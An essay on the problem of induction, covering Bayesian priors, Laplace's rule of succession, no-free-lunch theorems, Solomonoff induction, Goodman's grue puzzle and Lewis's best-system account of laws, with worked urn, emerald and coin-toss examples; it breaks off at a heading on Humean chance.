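Suppose an urn came from one of two workshops. The first fills its urns with nine white balls and one black, and the second with five of each. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. The first three are white.

To work out where the urn came from, this person needs a prior for each workshop, which is the probability they gave it before drawing any balls. They also need a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The likelihood of three white balls is 0.9³, or 0.729, for the first workshop and 0.5³, or 0.125, for the second. Bayes' rule combines the two:

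P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*).

Here P(*E*) is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors. If the person initially thought the workshops equally probable, the first now has a probability of about 85%, and the next ball has an 84% chance of being white. But if only one urn in a hundred comes from the first workshop, the same three balls raise its probability to less than 6%, and the chance of another white ball is 52%.

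The likelihoods can be calculated from the contents of the urns with simple arithmetic. The priors depend on what the person knows about the workshops, and people rarely know anything comparable about a regularity in nature.

If two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Popper called this result "shattering". Martin and colleagues adapt one of his examples, in which a birdwatcher works only in Raleigh. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. A million white swans in Raleigh would not favour either. This is the correct result, since the evidence doesn't distinguish the hypotheses, and the birdwatcher can test them by looking elsewhere. But nobody can observe the future yet, so if two hypotheses agree about everything up to now, only the priors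 can favour one of them.

### The rule of succession

Now suppose nobody knows what proportion *p* of the balls is white. Bayes, and later the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treated every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally probable. The probability that the first *n* balls are all white is then the average of *pⁿ* over all these values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability that the first *n* + *m* are all white is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next *m* balls will all be white after *n* white ones:

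(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

If all *n* balls drawn so far are white, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next is white. After 100 white balls, this is 101/102, or about 0.99. But the probability that the next hundred are all white is only 101/201, or about 0.50. If *r* of the *n* balls are white, the rule gives (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so 90 out of 100 gives about 0.89.

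The probability of an unbroken run falls towards zero as *m* grows, as with Price's million throws. So the probability that every future ball will be white is zero, however many white balls people have seen. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) calls this "probability dilution". In 1932, the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that avoids it (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). Harold Jeffreys also avoided it, by giving half the prior probability to *p* = 1 and spreading the other half evenly over the other values of *p*. The probability that *p* = 1 is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* white balls.

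The table shows what three people with different priors would expect after seeing the same 100 white balls.

| Prior | Next ball white | Next 100 all white | Every future ball white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence of colours equally probable | 0.50 | about 1 in 10³⁰ | 0 |
| Every proportion equally probable | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half on "all white", half spread over proportions | 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

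The last two people almost agree about the next ball but disagree badly about the next hundred. A record can be long enough that the choice of prior hardly affects a short forecast, while a longer forecast still depends mostly on that choice.

### Indifferent between which possibilities?

Laplace defended his prior with the principle of indifference, under which people with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them equal probabilities. But there is more than one way to list the possibilities.

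A bag holds two balls, each white or black. Someone who lists the colours in the order of drawing gives each of the four possibilities (white-white, white-black, black-white and black-black) a probability of 1/4. If the first ball is white, the second is white with probability 1/2. Someone else lists the possible numbers of white balls (0, 1 or 2) and gives each a probability of 1/3. If the first ball is white, the second is then white with probability 2/3. Both people know equally little about the bag and both have followed the principle of indifference, but only the one who counts white balls learns anything about the second ball from the first. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) traces the point back at least to George Boole, who observed in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is as likely to be black as white, past draws make no difference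 to what one should expect.

Michael Huemer defends the principle of indifference by applying it only to the possibilities that are most basic in explaining the others. When a machine fills a bag with balls, the colours of the individual balls are more basic if it tossed a coin to choose each one, whereas the number of white balls is more basic if it chose that number first. This is sensible, but people learn from experience how machines fill bags.

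A similar problem affects forecasts of rare events. Suppose a volcano has been quiet for the one year people have watched it. If they count that as one quiet year, Laplace's rule gives it a 2/3 chance of staying quiet for another year. If they count twelve quiet months, the chance is 13/25, or 52%, and if they count days, it is barely over 50%. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, offers a formula that does not depend on the unit. After a quiet period of length *T*, the chance of a further quiet period of length *t* is *T*/(*T* + *t*), which is exactly 1/2 here. Epoch AI recommends the formula only as a replacement for Laplace's rule and warns that it has most of the same problems. It also overestimates an event's probability in cases where Laplace's rule does.

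### When the order of events matters

The rule of succession also assumes, as Zabell (1989) states, that the draws are independent. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed how to replace this with an assumption about observable events alone. People treat observations as exchangeable if they give them the same joint probability in any order, so that white-white-black is as probable as black-white-white. De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of white and black balls as exchangeable has the same expectations as someone who believes the balls are drawn independently from an urn with an unknown proportion of each color, and has some prior over that proportion. So people can use the urn calculation for sunrises or loaves without believing that nature contains anything like an urn.

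The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that exchangeability is a natural way to make Hume's uniformity principle precise. It would be only part of it, however, because someone who thinks every sequence equally probable also treats the draws as exchangeable and never learns from them. Exchangeability also leaves open how fast people should learn. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to construct a logic of induction, arrived at a whole family of rules. If *Nᵢ* of the first *N* observations were of kind *i*, and there are *t* kinds, the probability that the next is of kind *i* is

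(*Nᵢ* + *k*) / (*N* + *kt*),

where *k* can be any positive number. With two colours and *k* = 1, this is Laplace's rule. After 100 white balls, *k* = 1 gives 99% for the next, but *k* = 1,000 gives only 52%.

Order matters in forecasting weather. Suppose one town has had five dry days followed by five wet ones, and another has alternated between dry and wet days, ending with a wet one. Both have had five wet days out of ten, so Laplace's rule gives each a 6/12 chance of rain tomorrow. This is a poor forecast for both towns, and a better forecaster would look separately at what happened after wet days. In the first town, all four days that followed a wet day were wet, and Laplace's rule applied to these alone gives a 5/6 chance of rain. In the second town, all four were dry, so the chance is 1/6. Mathematicians call the weaker assumption behind this method Markov exchangeability. The method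 would still miss a slow drift, such as a pump that breaks down a little more often each year.

### Why no method succeeds everywhere

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published results, now called no-free-lunch theorems, that seem to rule out a learning method that works whatever the world is like. Sequences of three binary digits give a simple illustration. One rule guesses 0 for the first digit and then guesses that each later digit will match the one before it. A contrary rule also starts with 0 but then guesses that each later digit will be the opposite of the one before it.

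| Sequence | Mistakes by the repeating rule | Mistakes by the contrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 3 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 possible rules makes no mistakes on one of the eight sequences, one mistake on three, two on three, and three on one. So if the sequences are equally probable, every rule is right half the time on average. Seeing the first two digits teaches us nothing about the third, just as the eleventh loaf still had a 1/2 chance of nourishing after ten good ones.

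Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average", but this average depends on a peculiar prior. Schurz points out that over endless sequences the prior amounts to certainty that half the digits are 1s and that no pattern would let a computer generate the sequence, even though it looks open-minded. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reasonably answer that Wolpert has to justify the prior and hasn't. They accept a weaker result that needs no prior: any method that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another method does well.

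They add that many standard methods in machine learning take a second input, a model, which represents what the user assumes about the problem. Suppose a baker wants to predict from weight, crust and smell which loaves will go mouldy within two days. Her model is a list of 1,000 possible rules, and she picks the one that made the fewest mistakes on 10,000 past loaves. On average, its error rate on new loaves will exceed that of the best rule on the list by at most

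√(ln 1,000 / 20,000),

or about 1.9 percentage points. This holds whatever makes bread go mouldy. If she perversely picked the rule with the most mistakes, she would end up just as close to the worst rule on the list. So one method is provably better than the other relative to her model.

The guarantee requires past and new loaves to be independent samples from the same source, and it helps little if all 1,000 rules are bad. She can defend her list and her assumption about the source only by appealing to experience, which raises Hume's question again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) repeats that no model has an absolute justification.

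### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was supposed to suit every problem. People can encode any data as binary digits, and a universal computer can run any program. Imagine choosing the program by tossing a fair coin for each of its digits. A particular program of *L* digits then comes up with probability 2⁻*ᴸ*, so a 10-digit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-digit program has a weight of about one in a million. The prior probability *M*(*x*) of a sequence *x* is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*. The probability that the next digit is 1 is

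*M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*),

where *x*1 is the sequence *x* followed by a 1. After 01010101, on any ordinary computer, short programs that keep alternating have much more weight than longer ones that stop.

If the process generating the digits is computable, meaning that a computer could calculate either the digits or their probabilities, then with probability 1 Solomonoff's predictions converge to the true probabilities. There is also a limit to how much worse the method can do than any one rival in its mixture. If a rival has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the mixture gives the whole sequence at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability the rival gives it, however long the sequence becomes.

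No computer can carry out the method, because some programs run forever without producing another digit and there is no general procedure for identifying them. People can calculate approximations that eventually come as close as they like to the right probabilities, but they cannot tell how close they are at any stage. Sterkenburg stresses in his 2026 survey that any version people can run loses the guarantee. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable method there is a computable sequence that defeats it.

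The predictions also depend on the chosen machine. A program for one universal machine will run on another if preceded by a translator program, so the shortest programs for the same sequence differ in length by at most the length of a translator. Solomonoff's defenders take this to mean that the choice of machine hardly matters, but a translator can be arbitrarily long. For example, someone who has just seen a hundred 1s can design a machine on which a very short program prints a hundred 1s and then only 0s. Under the prior based on that machine, the next digit is much more likely to be 0 than 1. Sterkenburg shows that every computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's on some machine, so people advised to approximate Solomonoff's method get almost no guidance on which method to use.

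Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the method works, because any prior that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis has the same kind of convergence guarantee, whichever hypotheses it favours. He makes a related point about neural networks. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that networks with randomly chosen settings tend to compute simple functions, by one measure of simplicity, and suggested that this helps explain why trained networks do well on new cases. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but sees it as one particular bias, and thinks researchers should ask which kinds of data it suits.

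### Consistency and Hume's argument

The British philosopher Colin Howson concluded in *Hume's Problem* (2000) that probability theory is a logic of consistency. Deductive logic shows what follows from premises but not whether the premises are true. Howson thought that probability theory likewise shows how people's degrees of belief should fit together, but not which prior to start with. For instance, someone who gives a die a 1/6 chance of landing on six and a 1/2 chance of landing on an even number must give six a 1/3 chance, supposing the number is even. If they then learn that the number is even, they should raise their degree of belief in six to 1/3. Philosophers call this way of revising beliefs conditionalisation.

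Howson later argued in *Hume's theorem* (2013) that the rules of probability support Hume's argument and that de Finetti's results do not defeat it. This seems right, because anyone who treats past and future loaves as exchangeable already has an expectation about loaves nobody has eaten, and a person can refuse to treat them that way without contradiction.

Popper and David Miller made a more extreme claim in 1983, that evidence always counts against the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond that evidence. In the earlier example of a bag of two balls, 0, 1 and 2 white balls are equally probable. If the hypothesis is that both balls are white, and the first ball turns out to be white, Popper and Miller identify the part that goes beyond this evidence as "both balls are white, or the first is not". Its probability falls from 5/6 to 2/3. But "the second ball is white" also goes beyond the evidence,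 and its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Anyone making a prediction cares about this second statement, so the argument does not rule out using probabilities to support induction once people have a suitable prior.

Costa, in contrast to Howson, follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in arguing that Hume's problem dissolves if we ask only that people hold coherent beliefs and revise them consistently. But coherence is too weak to dissolve the problem. Someone drawing balls without replacement from an urn that held fifty white and fifty black should coherently expect white less after each white ball. The person who thinks all sequences equally probable is also coherent, but never learns anything. Costa also cites a proof by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace that conditionalisation maximises expected accuracy, but the expectation is calculated from the person's own prior, so someone with a terrible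 prior will also expect to be accurate.

Howson claimed that his account solved Hume's problem in one sense, because it justifies the way people revise their beliefs even if nothing justifies their priors. Chloé de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues that the revision is justified only if the priors are. Under conditionalisation, people must keep as much of their earlier outlook as the evidence allows, and it is hard to see why they should preserve an unjustified outlook. For example, a man who starts out almost certain that no Irishman is witty would have to keep most of this prejudice after meeting his first witty Irishman.

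Howson could reply that consistency does not oblige the man to keep his prior, just as deductive logic does not oblige people to keep their premises. Someone who believes that all Irishmen are dull and that Jonathan Swift was Irish can give up the first belief instead of concluding that Swift was dull. This reply preserves the comparison with logic, but de Canson points out that a requirement people can meet by changing their priors does not tell them what to infer from the priors they have. She therefore has a good case against Howson's claim to have solved Hume's problem, but not against his more modest verdict, which does not refute Hume's argument.

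Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher whose work Howson drew on, thought it meaningless to ask whether someone's initial degrees of belief were justified. He proposed judging habits of mind by whether the beliefs they produce are mostly true. A follower of Hume can rank habits in a similar way, and both methods rely on past success to predict which habits will work next.

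## Which patterns may be projected: the grue problem

To judge a habit of mind by its past success, people first have to say what the habit is. A gemmologist who has seen only green emeralds and expects the next one to be green seems to have a habit of expecting emeralds to be green. In 1954 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described another habit that has the same record but leads to the opposite prediction. He called a property projectible if people may properly extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones, and asked what makes a property projectible.

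### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Goodman invented the word "grue". His definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives it, refers to some future time *t*. Let *t* be the start of 2030. Then:

A thing is grue if and only if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or it is blue and nobody does.

An object can be grue without changing colour. An emerald that miners first dig up in 2035 is grue if it is blue, even if it has always been blue.

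Every emerald in the gemmologist's notebook is green, and she examined all of them before 2030, so every one is also grue. Under a simple inductive rule, if all observed *A*s have been *B*, the next *A* will be *B*. If *B* is "green", the rule predicts that the first emerald anyone examines after *t* will be green. If *B* is "grue", it predicts that this emerald will be grue, which means blue. The same rule therefore gives contradictory predictions from the same observations.

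The problem also arises with ordinary words. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are, although the two inferences have the same grammatical form. Goodman calls the claim about copper lawlike. Its instances support it, and it also implies that if the coin in someone's hand were copper, it would conduct electricity. The claim about third sons does not imply that another man would be a third son if he walked into the room.

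Hume asked why anyone should expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Goodman's problem remains even if we grant that they do. The emeralds of 2030 will resemble earlier ones in being green if they are green, and in being grue if they are blue. So we can't use the uniformity principle to predict either colour until we specify which resemblances count.

Probability theory doesn't help either. Suppose the gemmologist has seen 100 emeralds. If she treats emeralds as exchangeable with respect to being green and uses Laplace's rule of succession, she gives the first emerald of 2030 a 101/102 chance of being green. If she does the same with grue, her calculation is equally coherent, but she gives that emerald a 101/102 chance of being blue.

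Goodman thought Hume's problem was a pseudo-problem, because deduction has no independent justification either. People accept a rule of logic because it fits the inferences they find valid, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls later called this mutual adjustment "reflective equilibrium". Goodman wanted to justify rules of induction in the same way, and the simple rule fails because it allows inferences about grue that nobody accepts. Like P. F. Strawson's appeal to the meaning of "reasonable", this approach leaves open whether the inferences people accept will have true conclusions.

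### The objection that "grue" mentions a time

Most people at first think "grue" is a trick, because its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not. Carnap proposed a rule that would exclude "grue" by allowing induction only with predicates whose definitions refer to no particular time or place.

Goodman answered by defining a partner for "grue". A thing is bleen if and only if it is blue and someone examines it before *t*, or it is green and nobody does. The table shows how the two pairs of words are related.

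| | Green thing | Blue thing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone examines it before *t* | grue | bleen |
| Nobody examines it before *t* | bleen | grue |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" with a date: a thing is green if and only if it is grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before *t*. To this speaker, "green" is the contrived word. Because the definitions are symmetrical, nobody can pick out the projectible words by their logical form.

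People can see whether a stone is green without knowing the date, and a light meter with no clock can detect it too, whereas telling grue from bleen requires knowing the date. This difference is real, but our knowledge of it depends on how eyes and meters have worked in past cases. A meter that has always shown "green" for green things has also always shown "green" for grue things. These two descriptions of the meter imply different readings for a blue stone in 2030.

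### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution looks at which words people have used. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often projected it, or projected another predicate that is true of the same things. Suppose two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records. Then the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. He calls a hypothesis projectible if it meets four conditions:

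- some examined cases support it;
- no known case violates it;
- some cases remain to be examined;
- other hypotheses override every hypothesis that conflicts with it.

"All emeralds are grue" meets the first three conditions in 2029, but people have projected "green" many times and "grue" almost never, so "all emeralds are green" overrides it. If two conflicting hypotheses meet the first three conditions and nothing overrides either, Goodman calls both nonprojectible.

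Goodman's entrenchment theory gives the right answer about emeralds, but it is less clear how it handles new scientific terms such as "electron", which nobody had projected when physicists introduced it. Goodman allowed a new predicate to inherit entrenchment from a suitably related older one, which helps in some cases. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that the theory is inadequate as a solution.

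The main weakness is that entrenchment is a fact about speakers, not emeralds. If a community had always projected "grue", its members should, by Goodman's rule, expect blue emeralds in 2030, and until then their predictions would be as accurate as ours. Goodman accepted that projectibility depends on the language people have used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his solution resembles Hume's, because it describes how people choose what to project without trying to justify the choice. The description is plausible, but a forecaster wants to know what colour the next emerald will be, and a long habit of saying "green" is evidence about that only if the habit reflects some property of emeralds.

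### Natural kinds

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people project a property when the things that have it are similar enough to form a kind. Green emeralds are similar in colour, but a green emerald and a blue one are not, even if both are grue.

Quine used the same idea to explain why a green leaf does not support the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a green leaf is a non-black non-raven. But non-ravens, which include leaves, shoes and planets, are too varied to form a kind.

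This makes projection depend on similarity. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine calls the sense of similarity an animal endowment, presumably a product of natural selection insofar as it leads to successful expectations. Animals whose expectations are usually wrong tend to die before they can breed. He adds that science gradually replaces this sense with standards based on theory. For example, a whale looks like a fish, but grouping it with cows better predicts how it breathes.

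Quine's account explains well why people find "green" natural and "grue" absurd, but it does not show that green things will still be green after 2030. An animal that expected ripe berries to be red and one that expected them to be red until 2030 and blue afterwards would have eaten equally well so far, so natural selection cannot have favoured either over the other.

Some philosophers doubt that the idea of a kind is clear enough to determine which patterns may be projected. Ian Hacking, for instance, argues in *Natural Kinds* (2007) that some classifications are more natural than others but that there are no natural kinds. A forecaster can accept this, because choosing between "green" and "grue" requires only judging which is more natural.

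### Natural properties

David Lewis drew such a comparison between properties themselves in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, so any two things share infinitely many properties, whether they are perfect duplicates or utterly unlike. To explain resemblance, he adds that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property genuinely resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. He thinks physicists discover the perfectly natural ones. Other properties are natural to a lesser degree, and Lewis later suggested measuring how natural they are by how briefly they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones. He also needs natural properties for his theory of laws, because otherwise a specially invented predicate could make any theory look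 simple.

On this view, green is more natural than grue whatever language people speak, which removes the main weakness of entrenchment. Lewis himself used the contrast to interpret thought, not to justify induction. He held that when we work out what someone believes, we should presume they are inclined to expect green things rather than grue ones.

Others have applied naturalness to induction directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* examines the simple proposal that a property is projectible to the degree that it is natural, and reports several difficulties:

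- Being electrically charged is probably much more natural than being green, but it does not take fewer observations to show that all emeralds are charged than that all are green.
- Brian Weatherson argues that "electron" is not highly projectible by itself. Finding one mass in all observed electrons is weak evidence about the rest until there is also evidence that electrons form a very natural class.
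- Theodore Sider worries that green and grue may both need infinitely long definitions in terms of fundamental physics. If so, Lewis's measure makes them equally natural.

Jade raises a further problem for the view that naturalness determines what it is reasonable to expect. In the nineteenth century the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that people had been using the word "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Being jade is therefore less natural than being turquoise. On this view, people before Damour should have been more cautious about generalising from pieces of jade than from pieces of turquoise. But nothing they knew distinguished the two cases, so it is hard to see how treating them alike was unreasonable.

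The jade example suggests that naturalness is more useful for explaining why an induction succeeded than for choosing which one to make. Norton's example of bismuth and wax suggests the same. People learn which properties are natural by doing science, which itself requires projecting some properties.

In practice people reject the grue hypothesis because of other things they know. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium absorb other colours, and no one has found a chemical process that depends on whether somebody looked at a stone before 2030. An opponent can put the date into the claims about chromium too, and then no observation made before 2030 will refute the whole set, which is Hume's problem again. But most forecasters disagree about less exotic alternatives, and knowledge of this kind can often decide between them.

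### The next number in a series

The same problem arises with numbers. When straight lines join every pair of points marked on a circle, they divide the circle into regions. The number of regions is greatest when no three lines cross at the same place inside the circle. For one to five points, the maximum is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. For six points it is 31, though nearly everyone expects 32.

| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
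|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| Crossings inside the circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| Regions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 57 |

The circle starts as one region. Each new line adds one region, plus another for every line it crosses, so the total is always one plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings. Each crossing comes from a different set of four points. For *n* points the number of regions is therefore

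1 + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24.

This agrees with doubling up to *n* = 5 and never again. Someone who knows why the regions appear can work out the sixth number without drawing anything, while someone who has only the five numbers cannot. Endlessly many formulas fit them. For example,

2ⁿ⁻¹ + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5)

gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for every value of *c*, because one of the brackets is zero each time. At *n* = 6 it gives 32 + 120*c*. So *c* = 0 predicts 32, *c* = −1/120 predicts 31, and a suitable *c* will predict any other number. The same method works for any finite series, however long.

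The usual advice is to choose the simplest curve that fits. This rules out most of the formulas above, but it works only if people agree on what to plot. Suppose a bakery made 100 loaves an hour in one year, 105 the next and 110 the year after. The owner can fit at least three straight lines to these figures, and a straight line is about as simple as a curve can be. She can plot loaves per hour, which rise by 5 a year. She can plot the same figures on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, and get growth of about 5% a year. Or she can plot seconds per loaf, which fall from 36 to about 34.3 and then to about 32.7.

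| What follows a straight line | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaves per hour | 100 | 105 | 110 | 150 | 200 |
| Logarithm of loaves per hour | 100 | 105 | 110.3 | 163 | 265 |
| Seconds per loaf | 100 | 105 | 110.5 | 191 | 2,100 |

The table's figures are in loaves per hour. The three forecasts differ by about half a loaf in year 2, too little to notice in a busy bakery, but by year 20 the highest is more than ten times the lowest. In year 21 the line for seconds per loaf reaches zero, which would mean infinitely many loaves an hour.

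Entrenchment does not settle this, because people have long used amounts, percentages and times per item. Simplicity does not settle it either, because each line is straight on its own graph. Any curve *y* = *f*(*x*) that always rises becomes a straight line if someone plots *f*⁻¹(*y*) against *x*. Choosing *f*⁻¹(*y*) as the quantity to plot is the numerical version of taking "grue" as a basic word.

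So a forecaster who says that the bakery's trend will continue also needs to state which quantity she is projecting, whether she expects it to change by equal amounts or equal percentages, and why she expects that to go on. Suppose the owner has installed one small oven each January, each baking five loaves an hour, and has room for six more. Then output should rise by five loaves an hour each year for six years and then level off. If she instead spends a fixed share of her profits on ovens and moves to larger premises when she needs to, output is more likely to grow by a constant percentage, for as long as customers keep buying the extra bread. Others can check these reasons by measuring the floor space or reading the accounts.

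## Laws of nature as the best summary of all events

A forecast seems safer if it rests on a law of nature than on a pattern that merely happens to have held. Goodman used this distinction to explain why one piece of copper is evidence about all copper. Mill needed it to deny that night causes day, and Lewis needs it to work out what would have happened without a given cause. A Humean can't say that laws differ from accidental patterns because they compel events, since that would bring back necessary connection, so he has to find another difference between a law and an accident that never has an exception.

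The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* illustrates the difficulty with two claims that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen discussed:

- Every gold sphere is less than a mile in diameter.
- Every uranium sphere is less than a mile in diameter.

Both are very probably true of the whole universe, past, present and future. A mile-wide ball of gold would weigh about 42 billion tonnes, roughly 200,000 times as much gold as people have ever mined. But someone who had that much gold could make one. Nobody could make such a ball of uranium, because a chain reaction would blow it apart long before it was finished. (Strictly, this applies to uranium-235, which reaches its critical mass in a ball about 17 centimetres across. Ordinary uranium is mostly another isotope, and a solid lump of it cannot sustain a chain reaction.)

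So the uranium claim looks like a law and the gold claim looks like an accident, although they have the same form and neither has an exception. Generality doesn't explain the difference, because the gold claim mentions no particular place, while Galileo's law of falling bodies, in its usual form, is about the Earth.

### From Mill to Lewis

Mill suggested in 1843 that to look for the laws of nature is to look for the fewest general propositions that together imply all of nature's regularities. In 1928 Frank Ramsey proposed that laws are the consequences of the axioms people would choose if they knew everything and organised it as simply as possible. He soon abandoned this idea, partly because nobody can know everything. Lewis revived it in 1973 without the appeal to people who know everything. In his version, one way of organising the facts can be the best even if nobody ever discovers it.

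On Lewis's best-system account, a regularity is a law of nature if and only if it follows from the best true deductive system. A deductive system consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them, and it is true if every statement in it is true. Lewis compares true systems by their simplicity and their strength, meaning how much information they give about what happens. A system whose only axiom is that 2 + 2 = 4 is very simple but nearly useless, while one that lists every fact as an axiom is as strong as possible but hopelessly complicated. The best system strikes "as good a balance as truth will allow" between simplicity and strength.

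This account gives the right answer about the spheres. Quantum theory probably belongs to the best system because it covers so much with so few axioms. Together with a description of uranium, it implies that no mile-wide uranium sphere will ever exist, but it does not imply the same about gold. Adding the gold claim as an axiom would make the system more complicated and hardly any more informative.

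The account also handles laws with no instances. Newton's first law describes bodies on which no forces act, and there may be no such bodies. The statement that all unicorns are unmarried is also true, because there are no unicorns, but only Newton's law belongs in a good system.

### The Humean mosaic

The best system summarises the Humean mosaic, which is all particular facts, past, present and future, with no necessary connections among them. Lewis described it as "just one little thing and then another". He held that everything else about our world, including its laws, causes and chances, depends on how these facts are arranged, a doctrine he called Humean supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. For example, two newspaper photographs with the same dots in the same places must show the same face.

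Lewis's doctrine goes further than Hume's own argument, which was about what people can perceive and conceive. The doctrine rules out hidden powers in a world like ours, while scholars still dispute whether Hume thought such powers exist.

Lewis also hoped that the basic facts would all be about the qualities of single points and the distances between them. Quantum physics makes this very hard to believe. Physicists can prepare two electrons so that measuring their spins in the same direction always gives opposite results, however far apart they are. On the textbook interpretation, neither electron has a definite spin before the measurement, so the state of the pair includes something that their separate states leave out. Loewer (2007), in *Laws and Natural Properties*, concludes that Humean supervenience is "dead" as a description of the actual world. But he points out that the best-system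 account survives, because a Humean can include the relation between the electrons in the mosaic and look for the best summary of the expanded mosaic.

Bhogal, in *Humeanism about Laws of Nature*, describes an objection that does not depend on physics. A world could contain just one particle, moving in a straight line at constant speed forever. This fits Newton's laws, under which a second particle would have pulled it off course. It also fits a law that everything moves in a straight line at constant speed, whatever else is around. So there seem to be two possible worlds with the same mosaic but different laws.

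Humeans usually reply that at most one of these worlds is possible. Helen Beebee adds that the example persuades only people who already think of laws as governing events. This is a fair answer to the charge that the example refutes Humeanism. But Humeans still have to accept that a physical theory might not be the law in a nearly empty universe, even though physicists routinely treat such a universe as one of the situations their theory allows.

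### A world of a thousand tosses

Suppose that the entire history of a world consists of 1,000 tosses of a coin, of which 800 land heads and 200 land tails, in no discernible order. (Loewer uses a run of twenty tosses with sixteen heads.) Three systems compete to summarise this history:

- The full list gives the result of every toss.
- The vague generalisation is that more tosses land heads than tails.
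- The chance law is that each toss has an 80% chance of landing heads, independently of the others.

Lewis added a third virtue, fit, to compare systems that contain chances. A system's fit is the probability it assigns to what actually happens. The chance law assigns the actual record a probability of 0.8⁸⁰⁰ × 0.2²⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁷²².

| System | Simplicity | Strength | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | Very poor, with 1,000 separate axioms | Perfect, since it rules out every other record | Contains no chances |
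| Vague generalisation | Excellent | Poor, since it rules out only about half of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records | Contains no chances |
| Chance law | Very good | Rules out no record completely | About 2⁻⁷²² |

Any law that leaves 1,000 tosses to chance gives each possible record a tiny probability on average, so a fit as low as 2⁻⁷²² can still be good. A law with a 50% chance of heads has a fit of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the 80% law fits about 5 × 10⁸³ times better.

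Lewis gave no formula for trading these virtues against each other, and Sider, in *Accept no substitutes*, calls the theory schematic until someone chooses particular measures. One possible measure, from information theory, is the number of binary digits needed to state the system plus the number still needed to specify the whole record once someone has the system. The vague generalisation might take 10 digits to state and the chance law 30, but the chance law then makes the record easier to specify, because people can use shorter codes for the likelier results.

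| System | Digits to state it | Digits to complete the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Vague generalisation | 10 | 999 | 1,009 |
| Chance law | 30 | 722 | 752 |

The chance law easily has the lowest total. Someone who cares much more about simplicity might count each digit in the first column twenty times. The totals are then 20,000 for the full list, 1,199 for the vague generalisation and 1,322 for the chance law, so the vague generalisation is best. If someone cares less about simplicity and counts each of those digits as half, the totals are 500, 1,004 and 737, and the full list is best. The chance law has the lowest total whenever each digit in the first column is given a weight between about 0.75 and 14.

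Meyer (2025) objects in *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds* that Lewis's account attributes laws even to worlds that have none. For instance, if half the tosses had landed heads in no particular order, some people would say that this world had no law, but the best system would probably give each toss a 50% chance of heads. A Humean can accept that this is a law, because Lewis's account only requires a law to summarise events well, and this one does so about as well as any short summary could.

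### Humean chance and belief

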